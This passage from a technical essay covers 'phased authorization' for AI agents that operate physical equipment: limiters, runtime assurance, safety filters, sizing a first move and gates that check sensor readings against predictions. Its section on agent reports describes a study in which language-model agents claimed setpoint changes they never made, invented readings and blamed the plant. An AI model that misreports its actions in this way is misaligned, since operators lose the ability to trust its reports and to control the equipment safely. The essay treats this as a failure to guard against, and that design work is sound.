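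These devices need no sensors and no estimate of the surroundings, but their designer must know the largest supply they will have to limit. The protection lapses if someone later raises the pressure in the pipe or fits a heavier tool to the arm, or if the AI can refill the measuring chamber without a new grant. Fixed limits also hinder later phases, which need more force or flow. One solution is to use a small bypass valve for the first move and keep the main valve locked until the gate releases it.

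Electronic limiters are easier to adjust, but that also makes them easier to set wrongly. IFA reports that many robot installations in earlier studies exceeded contact limits unnecessarily because their safety settings were wrong. An AI agent should not be able to change a limiter's settings. The limiter must also be reliable. For most Class II safety functions, one way to satisfy the 2025 standard is a rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or fewer than one in about 2.3 million hours. Class I robots may use less reliable safety functions because even their full force is below the pain threshold.

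### A simple controller that takes over

A mechanical stop can't enforce a rule such as "stay within a metre of the planned path", because the right moment to intervene depends on the robot's position, direction and speed. Runtime assurance can enforce such rules by monitoring the system as it operates and overriding it when necessary. Aircraft engineers normally establish during design that software is safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for that process or have not gone through it. These include commercial software developed outside the traditional aerospace standards, as most AI models are.

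The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller drives the machine, while a simple, verified one stands by. Before each command takes effect, a decision module predicts the resulting state and checks whether the simple controller could still recover from there without crossing the limit. The command goes through if it could; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The switch has to happen well before the machine reaches the limit, since a robot already there and moving outwards can't turn back in time.

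To do this, engineers must know all the states from which the simple controller can recover, which they calculate from a model of the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, show how much can go wrong if the model is incomplete. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the team repeatedly reversed its steering to imitate a fault. In simulation, where the robot behaved exactly as in the model, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep it within that limit. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres.

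With the same setting, the physical robot strayed by up to 11.44 metres. The model did not include effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead kept the robot within a metre in seven of nine test combinations, with a worst deviation of 1.11 metres. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept it within a metre in all nine, with a worst deviation of 0.69 metres.

Jäger and colleagues then gave control to a learned policy, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With predictions reaching 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track, and the simple controller intervened briefly about once per run. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures, and this policy seldom came near the limit. The tests with deliberate faults are more useful evidence. They also show that the setting that worked was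 found by trial and error on the real machine, so the original mathematical proof no longer covers it. The protection no longer holds when the machine departs from the model by more than the tests covered, or when the position estimate is wrong.

### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function makes the machine slow down as it approaches a limit. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit, such as the remaining distance to an obstacle. Every command must then satisfy

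$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. If *h* is a distance, the robot may approach no faster than *α* times the distance left. A filter tests each command against this rule and, if the command breaks it, substitutes the closest one that doesn't.

The constant *α* has to suit the machine's brakes. The warehouse robot can brake at up to 1.6 m/s² and has 0.6 metres left after its safety margin. With *α* = 1 per second, it may travel at 0.6 m/s and must at first slow down at 0.6 m/s², which is well within its limit. With *α* = 2, it may travel at 1.2 m/s but must at first slow down at 2.4 m/s², which it can't do. The filter would therefore approve a speed from which the robot can't obey the rule, even if there were no delay.

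Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a safety filter on a physical robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to place objects, such as a sugar cube in a cup, while a bottle or box obstructed its path. A person moved the obstacle by hand, and a depth camera tracked it. The filter represented the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the obstacle as a sixth. It adjusted the policy's command twenty times a second to keep the arm and the obstacle apart.

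The arm attempted each of four tasks four times with the filter and four times without it. It touched the hazard in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task 13 times without the filter and 11 times with it. The sample is small, but if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap in contacts this large only about 1% of the time.

The remaining contacts are unsurprising, because the mathematical guarantee holds only if the hazard stays still, its shape and the arm's position are known exactly, and a safe command always exists. None of these conditions was met on the real arm. In simulation, when Agarwal and Raghunathan moved the hazard 50 mm without updating the filter's estimate, the filter kept only 28% of its benefit. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the system misidentified the hazard and protected the wrong object. The elbow and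 upper arm had no protection.

When the filter finds no command that satisfies the rule, it passes the policy's original command to the arm. This would be unacceptable under phased authorization, where a filter on a first move should put the robot into a hold instead. Contact still occurred in 3 of 16 attempts, so the limits on force and speed must make such contact tolerable.

A filter must also account for what the robot is carrying. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one that covers the whole arm and treats a held object as part of it. In simulation, the arm avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 76.7% when the filter ignored the held object and 23.1% with no filter. They also ran the filter at 150 Hz on a physical arm, which completed two pick-and-place tasks in one continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The trial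 shows that the method can run in real time, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. The filter's safety guarantee requires sensors that never underestimate the size of an obstacle and motors that closely follow the commanded speeds. The guarantee also fails if an obstacle moves faster than the sensors can track or the arm can dodge.

### Calculating every possible outcome

Reachability analysis starts from a range of possible conditions and calculates every state the machine could reach within a given time. If any of those states is unsafe, the system refuses the command or a backup controller takes over. The stopping-distance formula can serve as a very simple version of this analysis. If the warehouse robot's delay is between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds and its braking is between 0.8 and 1.6 m/s², then at 1.2 m/s it needs between 0.95 and 1.7 metres, and the first move has to allow for the larger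 figure.

This method suits first moves because it gives the worst case directly, but it needs a model of the machine and reliable bounds on everything uncertain. The result no longer holds if the floor is more slippery or a gust is stronger than those bounds allow. Real machines also have curved, interacting motions, which the calculation has to enclose in simpler, slightly larger shapes. The excess grows with each time step, so the analysis may rule out safe moves.

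It can also be too slow to run while the machine is moving. Jäger and colleagues avoided this by doing the heavy calculation in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the simple controller. The robot could then check a command in 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst. Designers can do the same for a first move because they know its type and maximum size before the AI system proposes it. They can calculate the permitted speeds, volumes or durations for a range of conditions and store them in the gate, which should refuse any first move in conditions outside that range.

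## Choosing the size and number of phases

The limits calculated so far give the maximum size of the first move. The move also has a minimum size, because its effect must be large enough for sensors to measure. A trickle of steam that warms the tank by a hundredth of a degree does no harm, but it doesn't show whether the valve works. These two limits set the size of the first move, and the precision of the first measurement determines how large the second phase can be.

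### The two bounds

Suppose the full action should warm the tank by *D* degrees, and its operators can accept a temperature up to *E* degrees above plan. In the worst credible case the tank responds *K* times as strongly as predicted. If the agent supplies a fraction *f* of the steam, the planned rise is *fD* and the worst is *KfD*. The difference must not exceed *E*, so

$$f \le \frac{E}{(K-1)\,D}$$

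The full action is a planned 20 °C rise in the tank's temperature, and the acceptable excess is 3 °C. *K* is 3 because the tank might be only a third full. The first move can then be at most 3/40, or 7.5%, of the full action. Its planned rise is 1.5 °C, and its worst-case rise is 4.5 °C.

The floor depends on the thermometer. Suppose its readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 °C. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces this to *σ*/√*n*. The gate has to tell the predicted rise of 1.5 °C from no rise at all, which would suggest a stuck valve, and from a rise of 3 °C, which would suggest a half-full tank. It can do this by accepting any average between the two midpoints, 0.75 °C and 2.25 °C. For a 0.1% chance of error at each midpoint, the midpoint must be *z* = 3.09 standard deviations from the true value. This gives

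$$f \ge \frac{2z\sigma}{D\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \left(\frac{2z\sigma}{fD}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2 \times 3.09 \times 0.5}{1.5}\right)^2 \approx 4.24$$

The gate therefore needs five readings. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives a general formula for choosing between two hypotheses that yields the same 4.24. A tripled response is further from the prediction than a doubled one, so it is easier to detect with the same five readings.

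The number of readings needed to confirm a move is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so halving the first move to 3.75% would require 17 readings. A smaller move is safer but takes much longer to confirm, so designers should normally start at the ceiling.

Sometimes a first move large enough to measure is too large to tolerate. For example, if the thermometer's noise is 2 °C and there is time for only ten readings, the first move would have to be at least 19.5% of the action to be measurable but at most 7.5% to be tolerable. If the designers used 7.5% anyway, the gate would have about a 12% chance of accepting a doubled response as correct.

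A better thermometer, a longer hold, or evidence that rules out the worst response can solve this. If a level gauge showed that the tank was at least half full, *K* would fall to 2 and the ceiling would rise to 15%. Two readings from the original 0.5 °C thermometer would then be enough. If the bounds still cross after such changes, the action isn't suitable for a small start and needs one of the alternatives described earlier.

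### From the first reading to the last phase

When the average falls between 0.75 °C and 2.25 °C, the gate rules out a missing or doubled response. The response may still differ from the prediction, and small errors matter more in a larger phase.

The average of five readings has a standard deviation of 0.22 °C, and 3.09 times that is 0.69 °C. If the average is 1.5 °C, the true rise is very likely between 0.81 °C and 2.19 °C, which puts the tank's response within 46% of the predicted strength.

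The next hold can come at a fraction *F* of the full action, provided that a response 46% too strong would still keep the tank within 3 °C of plan:

$$0.46 \times 20 \times F \le 3 \quad \Rightarrow \quad F \le 0.326$$

After rounding down slightly, the second phase can run to 32% of the action. At that point the planned rise is 6.4 °C and the worst-case rise is about 9.3 °C.

The average of five more readings at the second hold has the same uncertainty of 0.69 °C, but this is now only 11% of the planned rise. If the average again matches the prediction, completing the action could overshoot by at most 0.11 × 20, or about 2.2 °C, so the third phase can be the last.

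These figures apply only if the readings match the predictions. An average of 2.2 °C at the first hold would pass the check, but the response could then be as much as 1.93 times the prediction, and the next hold would have to come at 16%. The gate should calculate each envelope from the reading itself, because a pass alone doesn't show how large the response could be.

The calculation also assumes that the starting temperature is known exactly. If the gate has to measure it with the same thermometer, noise in both averages adds to the error, and the first hold needs nine readings before the move and nine after it. Anything else that warms the tank in the meantime, such as sunlight, will look like part of the response.

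The readings must also settle before the gate uses them. Suppose the gate reads the thermometer when only half of the rise has appeared. A tank that responds twice as strongly as expected will then show a rise of exactly 1.5 °C. The gate will allow 32%, and the temperature will eventually rise by 12.8 °C instead of 6.4 °C.

A reading below the prediction should never enlarge the next phase, because the effect may be delayed. For example, an average of 1.0 °C would pass, and the formula would then allow the whole remaining action at once because the response seems too weak to overshoot. A clearly low reading should lead to a hold until someone knows the cause. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that all the readings share, so the design of the observation has to address it.

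### When the response strengthens

The most important assumption is that the response stays the same throughout the action. Suppose instead that the tank's contents react and give off heat, so that each unit of steam has about 4% more effect for every degree the tank has already warmed. If *x* is the rise that the plan predicts, the true rise is

$$T = -\frac{\ln(1 - 0.04x)}{0.04}$$

At the first hold the tank has warmed by 1.55 °C instead of 1.5 °C, a difference far too small for the thermometer to detect. At the second hold it has warmed by 7.4 °C instead of 6.4 °C. A gate that tests only for a missing or doubled response would accept this result and allow the third phase, which would warm the tank by 40 °C instead of 20 °C.

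A gate that recalculates the envelope from each reading does better but still fails. It detects the extra degree and limits the third phase to 57% of the action, but at 57% the temperature has already risen 15.2 °C, which is 3.8 °C more than the planned 11.4 °C. The gate set that limit by extrapolating from the response measured up to 32%.

If the effect doubled every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb for chemical reaction rates, the first reading would still be only 1.58 °C. But the equation would have no finite solution beyond 72% of the action, which corresponds to a runaway. More readings at the first hold would hardly help, because the tank behaves almost normally there.

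A safer method assumes that further steam could have the worst credible effect, three times the plan, regardless of the response measured so far. Each further 1% of the action could then add 0.4 °C to the excess. After a matching reading, the excess may already be 0.69 °C, which leaves 2.31 °C, so the next phase can cover only 2.31/0.4, or about 5.8% of the action. The second hold therefore comes at 13% instead of 32%.

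With the strengthening response, this method works as intended. The measured excess grows, each phase is smaller than the last, and progress stops a little before the halfway point without exceeding the 3 °C limit. The agent would then have to submit a new proposal with a better prediction. Reactor operators also take small steps and measure repeatedly as they approach criticality, where the response to each step grows sharply.

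### Fixed, geometric and uncertainty-based growth

Later phases can therefore grow in several ways. Fixed steps cover the same amount each time. Geometric growth multiplies the total by a constant, for example doubling it. Uncertainty-based growth goes as far as the last measurement allows. The table compares them for the tank, assuming each phase takes 10 minutes to settle, five readings take about another minute, and every reading matches the plan. The last column shows how strong the response could become during the final large phase without exceeding the 3 °C limit.

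| Growth rule | Holds, as a share of the full action | Phases | Time | Strongest tolerable response in the final large phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps of 5.8% after the first move | 7.5%, 13%, 19% and so on | About 17 | About 3 hours | 3 times the plan |
| Doubling | 7.5%, 15%, 30%, 60%, 100% | 5 | 55 minutes | 1.29 times the plan |
| Uncertainty-based | 7.5%, 32%, 100% | 3 | 33 minutes | 1.17 times the plan |

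The faster rules save time by relying on the response staying the same. In the uncertainty-based plan, the last phase covers more than two thirds of the action, so a response 17% too strong uses up the whole margin. Doubling is often a convenient compromise, but it is not inherently safer than other rules. With the strengthening response above, doubling would bring the tank to 16.3 °C at the 60% hold, 4.3 °C over plan.

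Knowing the equipment better helps more than refining the rule for sizing phases. If laboratory tests showed that the response could never exceed 1.5 times the prediction, the first move could be 30% of the action and each later step about 23%. The action would then take about four phases instead of 17, still without assuming that the response is constant. Designers without such tests can use the uncertainty-based size but cap it at the distance over which they have good reason to trust the extrapolation.

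Extra phases also increase the chance of a false hold, in which a gate stops a correct action. If that chance is 0.1% at each gate, the total is 0.3% over three gates and about 1.7% over 17.

Another option is to take more readings and use fewer phases. With 48 readings at the first hold, the uncertainty would shrink from ±46% to ±15%, and the second phase could complete the action. If the readings are 10 seconds apart, this takes about 29 minutes in total, four minutes less than the three-phase plan. It's a poor choice for the tank, because it saves little time and extrapolates thirteenfold from a single small rise. It would be more suitable for equipment that takes hours to settle and whose response is well understood.

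### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

The gate does not have to fix the number of readings in advance. It can use a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to update the evidence after each reading and stop once one explanation is sufficiently more likely than the other.

For the tank, a reading of *y* degrees changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the predicted rise and a doubled one by

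$$\frac{(y-3)^2 - (y-1.5)^2}{2\sigma^2} = 6\,(2.25 - y)$$

The gate adds these amounts up. To keep the error at 0.1%, it rules out a doubled response when the total reaches ln 999, or about 6.9. It keeps a similar total to rule out no rise, and releases the next phase when both totals have reached 6.9. A reading of 1.5 °C adds 4.5 to each total, so two such readings are enough. One reading is never enough, because a value low enough to rule out a doubled response is too low to rule out no rise. When the tank responds correctly, the test takes just under three readings on average, compared with five for the fixed test.

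Doerks and colleagues calculated that when both kinds of error have the same limit, such tests always save between 36% and 75% on average, and save more as the limit becomes stricter. The saving is 51% at a 5% error rate, 58% at 1% and 64% at 0.1%. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) likewise puts the saving in sampling time at about 50%. Doerks and colleagues' calculation assumes that evidence arrives continuously, so it is only approximate for a handful of readings. For the tank, it would give an average of 1.5 readings, below the minimum of two. It is a better guide for noisy sensors. The thermometer with 2 °C of noise needs 68 readings in a fixed test and would need roughly 25 in a sequential one.

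A gate will usually have different limits for its two errors, because a false release is worse than a false hold. Suppose the designers allow one false release in a million wrong responses but a 5% chance of a false hold. The formulas of Doerks and colleagues then give an average saving of about 37% when the response is correct and 85% when it is wrong. This suits a gate because it holds quickly and releases more slowly. With some very strict and unequal limits, however, the saving in the slower case almost disappears.

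The test has two drawbacks for phased authorization. It shortens only the reading, but most of the time in the tank is spent settling. It also gives a less precise estimate for sizing the next phase. After two readings the response is known only to ±73%, so the second hold must come at 20% instead of 32%. The gate then needs seven readings there, instead of the original plan's three, before the third phase can finish the action, which brings the total to nine readings instead of eight.

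A response halfway between the alternatives, such as 1.5 times the prediction, can also keep the test undecided for a long time. Designers therefore need to limit the number of readings. If the test is still undecided at the limit, the gate blocks the next phase.

### Learning safe settings from trials

Some machines repeat the same action many times, and each trial can show which settings are safe to try next. *Safe Bayesian optimization* uses these results to choose the next settings automatically. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

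The user supplies a safety threshold *h* and at least one setting that is already known to be safe. After each trial, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting, including those not yet tried. The margin is narrow near past trials and wide far from them. A new setting *x′* counts as safe if, for some setting *x* already in the safe set,

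$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$$

where *ℓ*(*x*) is the lower end of the estimate at *x*, *d* is the distance between the two settings, and *L* is the steepest rate at which the result can change. This is the reasoning behind the 5.8% steps for the tank, where the remaining margin divided by the steepest possible slope gave the distance to the next hold.

Among the safe settings, SafeOpt identifies those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain of them. The safe set may stay the same for several trials until enough evidence accumulates to expand it. Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every trial is safe with high probability and the algorithm comes close to the best setting it can reach through safe ones. It can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a better setting. They tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, film ratings and data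 from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats.

The first test on a robot came soon afterwards. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small commercial drone. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of two controller settings, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. It began with a stable but slow combination.

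The safe optimizer's first few trials were close to the starting point. It took larger steps once it had established a safe region, then made small adjustments around the best setting. None of the 30 experiments fell below the minimum performance score used as the safety threshold. An ordinary optimizer would have begun with an unstable setting because uncertainty was greatest there. However, thirty successes are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the trials had been independent, a true failure rate of nearly 10% could have produced the same result.

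The proof holds only if the margin of uncertainty is wide enough, and the theoretically correct width is difficult to calculate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced this width with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, as in the drone tests, which forfeits the guarantee. In simulations for the 2024 paper that this one summarizes, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, SafeOpt with such a rule broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function.

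Even the correct formula needs an upper bound on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a measure of the function's complexity. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. In simulations for *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), SafeOpt frequently violated safety constraints when the bound was too small, including by crashing a simulated lunar lander. When the bound was too large, it mostly explored slowly or stopped early. The paper's method estimates the bound from data, and it tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a balancing device on a rotating arm, in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

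Fiedler and colleagues take a simpler approach, in which the safety guarantee depends only on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. Engineers can understand what a maximum slope means and can often estimate it from physics or a detailed simulation, so this approach suits a gate best. If the true slope is steeper than assumed, this guarantee fails too.

Sensor noise can violate the other assumptions. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) showed that standard methods violated limits when the noise varied with the setting and occasionally produced large errors. Their method draws many samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its noise bound. It violated no limits in 200 iterations with a simulated robot arm, but its users must supply a correct noise model.

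*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the unknown function itself. Its algorithm generates many functions that fit the data so far and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as limits. These limits can allow for sudden jumps, which most earlier methods handle badly, if the designers included jumps in the model. The algorithm tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 20 iterations without a violation.

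Practice lags behind this research. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 studies on physical hardware, finds that most practical applications of safe optimization still fix the margin at two or three standard deviations. This may produce usefully cautious behaviour, but it often invalidates the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that violations occur mainly while the algorithm explores the edge of the safe region. Wider margins reduce violations but require more trials. The paper also recommends physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns.

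In the drone, pendulum and robot-arm experiments, the algorithm tuned a controller over repeated trials. No general-purpose AI agent issued the commands, and each trial ran to its end without pausing for confirmation. A gate could still use such an algorithm to set the envelopes for an action an agent performs every day. The algorithm and its assumptions would have to be outside the agent's control, and the first safe setting would have to come from a worst-case calculation like the one for the tank.

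### Actions that steer and probe

The first move of a phased action both starts the job and tests the equipment. Control theorists have studied this double purpose since 1960–61, when Alexander Feldbaum coined the term *dual control*. As *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, an ordinary adaptive controller learns from past measurements, while a dual controller also accounts for what it will learn from future ones. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), Feldbaum observed that the best controllers for uncertain systems tend to both regulate and experiment.

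Learning about a system conflicts with controlling it, since disturbing the system more usually gives better estimates but worse control in the meantime. An exact solution would have to weigh every possible future measurement and the best reaction to each, which is impractical for most real systems. Engineers therefore either approximate that calculation or add deliberate test disturbances to an ordinary controller. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes a method similar to phased authorization, in which the controller first applies a probing input for a limited time. The designers then use the data to build a controller that stays stable despite the remaining uncertainty.

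The benefit of a probe depends on what it is designed to measure. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compares three strategies in a numerical example: no probing, random probing, and probing aimed at the uncertainties that affect later performance. Random and targeted probing had the same control cost during exploration. Random probing slightly improved control afterwards, but not enough to offset the control cost it added during exploration. Targeted probing had the lowest total control cost.

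The best probe for the tank depends on what the operators are unsure about. If they don't know how full it is, they can find out with a small burst of steam at the starting temperature. If they suspect that the contents react more strongly when warm, extra readings at 7.5% are of little use, and the gate needs additional holds at higher temperatures, perhaps at 13% and 19%.

A dual controller normally minimizes total cost, so it may accept some risk of overheating to gain information that saves time later. Phased authorization does not permit that trade. The agent may propose the most informative probe it can find, but the probe's worst credible result must stay within the 3 °C that the operators agreed to accept.

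## Specifying what the sensors must confirm

A first move of the right size is useless if the gate then checks the wrong signal. When the agent opens the steam valve, the control system can report that it accepted the command, that the valve's motor ran and that the valve moved, even if the tank stays cold, for example because someone has shut off the steam further up the pipe. Only the thermometer in the tank measures the effect the agent predicted.

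A command can also take effect and still do harm. *OperAItor* (2026) tests ways of checking an AI agent's commands to a simulated chemical process. It notes that an interface may accept a command that is within the permitted range but makes the process worse or brings an emergency trip closer.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, mistook a command for its effect. A relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system but then stuck open, and water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The plant had added this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so someone had seen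 the need to confirm the valve's position but chose a signal that couldn't do so.

Other instruments could have revealed the leak. The plant's procedures required operators to close a backup valve whenever the pipe behind the relief valve was hotter than 130 °F (54 °C). The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but the backup valve was still open. The President's Commission also found that the operators lacked adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened. They had little reason to worry about a hot pipe because they had neither a normal baseline nor a prediction to compare it with.

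The operators were more concerned about the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel below the valve, but that level was a poor guide to the amount of water around the reactor core. In a similar incident at another plant in 1977, the level had risen while the pressure fell. The operators feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core then had no water around it for long periods and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped this damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the emergency cooling.

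### Reports from AI agents

An AI agent's own account of what it did is another unreliable signal. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents based on large language models change setpoints on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents brought the dew point or temperature into the target range in 12 of 14 runs, but in at least four runs they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented readings of the new value. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

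Every real command went through a separate software layer that wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. This readback confirms only that the controller holds the new setpoint. The chamber takes hours to respond, and its temperature rises by at most about 0.2 °C for each degree of change in the supply-air setpoint.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement for robots, in which the language model must include an expected observable outcome with each action. The software records the proposed action, the issued command and the observed outcome separately. However, the model itself checks whether the observed outcome matches the expected one. Under phased authorization, the gate must make that comparison.

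### Writing the specification

A confirmation specification states what the sensors must show before the gate releases the next phase. It starts with the predicted effect, given as a number with a unit, a place and a time. For the tank's first move, this is a rise of 1.5 °C at a particular thermometer ten minutes after the steam starts. "The tank will get warmer" would be useless, because sunshine alone could make it true. The agent may supply the prediction, but the people responsible for the equipment must set the tolerance. Otherwise, the agent could choose a range as wide as 0 to 20 °C and almost never be wrong.

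The measured quantity should be as close as possible to the hazard. A command usually acts through a chain of events, and a sensor misses any fault that occurs after the point where it measures. In *Agibot*, Islam, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) describe a small farm robot they built with checks at several points in such a chain. Encoders show whether the wheels turned as commanded, a light sensor shows whether a seed dropped into the dispenser, and a camera checks the result afterwards. The light sensor can't detect a seed that lands in the wrong place, but the camera may. At Three Mile Island, a position switch on the valve would have been better than the indicator light, but a valve can reach its closed position and still leak, so measuring the escaping water would have been better still.

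Sensors near the hazard are often slow, so adding a faster one earlier in the chain can help. For example, a valve-position sensor on the tank could stop the action within seconds if the valve opened too far, but its reading alone should never be enough to release the next phase.

Engineers also need to check that each signal is labelled correctly. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out that they must match every measurement channel to a physical quantity and a sign convention before the equipment enters service. If they get this wrong, the gate may read the neighbouring tank or treat a fall in temperature as a rise.

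The sensor's range must cover wrong outcomes as well as the predicted one. Several instruments at Three Mile Island went off scale during the accident. If the tank's thermometer could show no more than 2 °C above the starting temperature, a rise of 4.5 °C would appear as 2 °C, which is within the tolerance of 0.75 to 2.25 °C. The gate should therefore treat a reading at the end of the scale as missing.

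The specification also needs an earliest and a latest time for the reading. The earliest depends on how quickly the effect settles. In many heating processes, the fraction of the final change that has appeared after a time *t* is about

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

where *τ* is the time constant. If the tank has a time constant of 2 minutes, 99% of the rise has appeared after 10 minutes. Joo and Kim's chamber has a time constant of about 3 hours, so only 28% of a temperature change would appear in the first hour, and 95% would take 9 hours. The latest time matters because a late reading may no longer describe the action. Heat leaks away, other equipment starts up, or somebody draws off liquid.

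Finally, the specification lists side effects that must not occur, such as a rise in pressure or any warming of the neighbouring tank. Each needs a sensor that can detect it and that takes readings often enough to catch it. In *RoboJev*, a study of software that judges robot videos, Chen (2026) warns that a system checking only a few frames can miss a brief spill.

The table gives illustrative specifications for the tank and for a robot that lifts an unfamiliar box off a table.

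| Item | Tank: first burst of steam | Robot: first lift of 3 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect | Temperature rises by 1.5 °C | Load on a scale under the table falls by 40 N |
| Tolerance | 0.75 to 2.25 °C, average of five readings | 36 to 44 N |
| Earliest reading | 10 minutes after the steam starts | 0.5 seconds after the arm stops |
| Latest reading | 15 minutes after the steam starts | 2 seconds after the arm stops |
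| Must not appear | Pressure up by 0.1 bar, or neighbouring tank warmer by 0.75 °C | Box tilts by more than 2 degrees, or another box moves |
| Check for other causes | Readings for 10 minutes beforehand with the valve shut | Steady scale beforehand, then lower the box and lift it again |

### Ruling out other causes

A reading can match the prediction for the wrong reason. Suppose the steam valve is stuck shut, but sunlight warms the tank by 0.5 °C during the ten-minute wait. The average of five readings has a standard deviation of 0.22 °C, and the gate accepts the valve as working if that average exceeds 0.75 °C. The sunlight raises the chance of accepting the stuck valve from less than 0.1% to about 13%.

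The usual remedy is a baseline. The gate measures the temperature ten minutes before the steam starts, again at the start, and again ten minutes later. If the background trend is steady, the steam's own effect is

$$T_{10} - 2T_0 + T_{-10}$$

where each *T* is an average of several readings and the subscript is the time in minutes. The variance of this estimate is six times that of a single average, so each average needs 26 readings instead of five to keep the chance of error at 0.1%.

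A baseline can be misleading if the equipment is still recovering from an earlier disturbance. Joo and Kim set their temperature target relative to the average of the previous hour, and two of the six temperature runs missed it. Both runs began after daytime experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium. Both also had other problems, since one agent issued no commands for three hours and the safety rules stopped the other run after 41 minutes. But a heating command that works may still appear to have failed if the chamber is already cooling.

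A second small pulse gives stronger evidence, because a coincidence is unlikely to repeat at the right moment. The gate closes the valve, checks that the temperature levels off, and then allows another burst at a time the agent can't predict. If the temperature rises again by the expected amount, steam is almost certainly the cause. The pause also shows whether the valve can close. Both pulses must fit within the limit for the first move, so each can be only half as large, and the gate then needs at least 17 readings to confirm each one.

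### A format for predictions and observations

The August 2026 draft of *Model-to-Matter* by Schrock and its companion draft on outcomes define a data format for much of such a specification. Before the action, the authorization includes a list of predicted effects. Each entry gives the type of effect, the exact target and a test, such as "at least", "within a range" or, for side effects, "absent". An entry can also specify whether the evidence must come from the executor (the party that carries out the action), a system of record or an independent observer. The authorized action contains a digest of the list, a short code calculated from its contents, so any later change to a prediction can be detected.

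After the action, each source signs its own observation. The signed record identifies the action, the operation, the facility and the period of measurement, so a good reading from another site or an earlier run doesn't count. An independent observer needs its own cryptographic key and must be outside the executor's control domain (the set of systems the executor controls), so a second key held by the executor doesn't qualify. The party that relies on the evidence sets the permitted measurement period and the longest acceptable delay, and the party that presents the evidence can't relax these limits.

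Comparing the observations with the predictions can give three results. Two of them, "in bounds" and "divergent", appeared in the earlier power-meter example. A single failed test makes the whole result divergent. The third, "incomparable", means that the evidence is authentic but doesn't fit the test, for instance because a meter reported "normal" where the test needs a number. "Indeterminate" is a state separate from these results, and it applies when required evidence is missing, late, unauthenticated or from the wrong source.

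Schrock's format lets the executor confirm any prediction that doesn't specify a source, for compatibility with an older format. An agent's controller could then confirm an effect by its own report, which would repeat the mistake of the light at Three Mile Island. The drafts also don't limit how wide a predicted range can be. A signature shows who reported a reading but doesn't show that it is true, and Schrock acknowledges that a sensor may be biased or installed in the wrong place.

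The evidence for the format is still limited to software tests and synthetic demonstrations, and Schrock reports no independent implementation.

### Missing evidence

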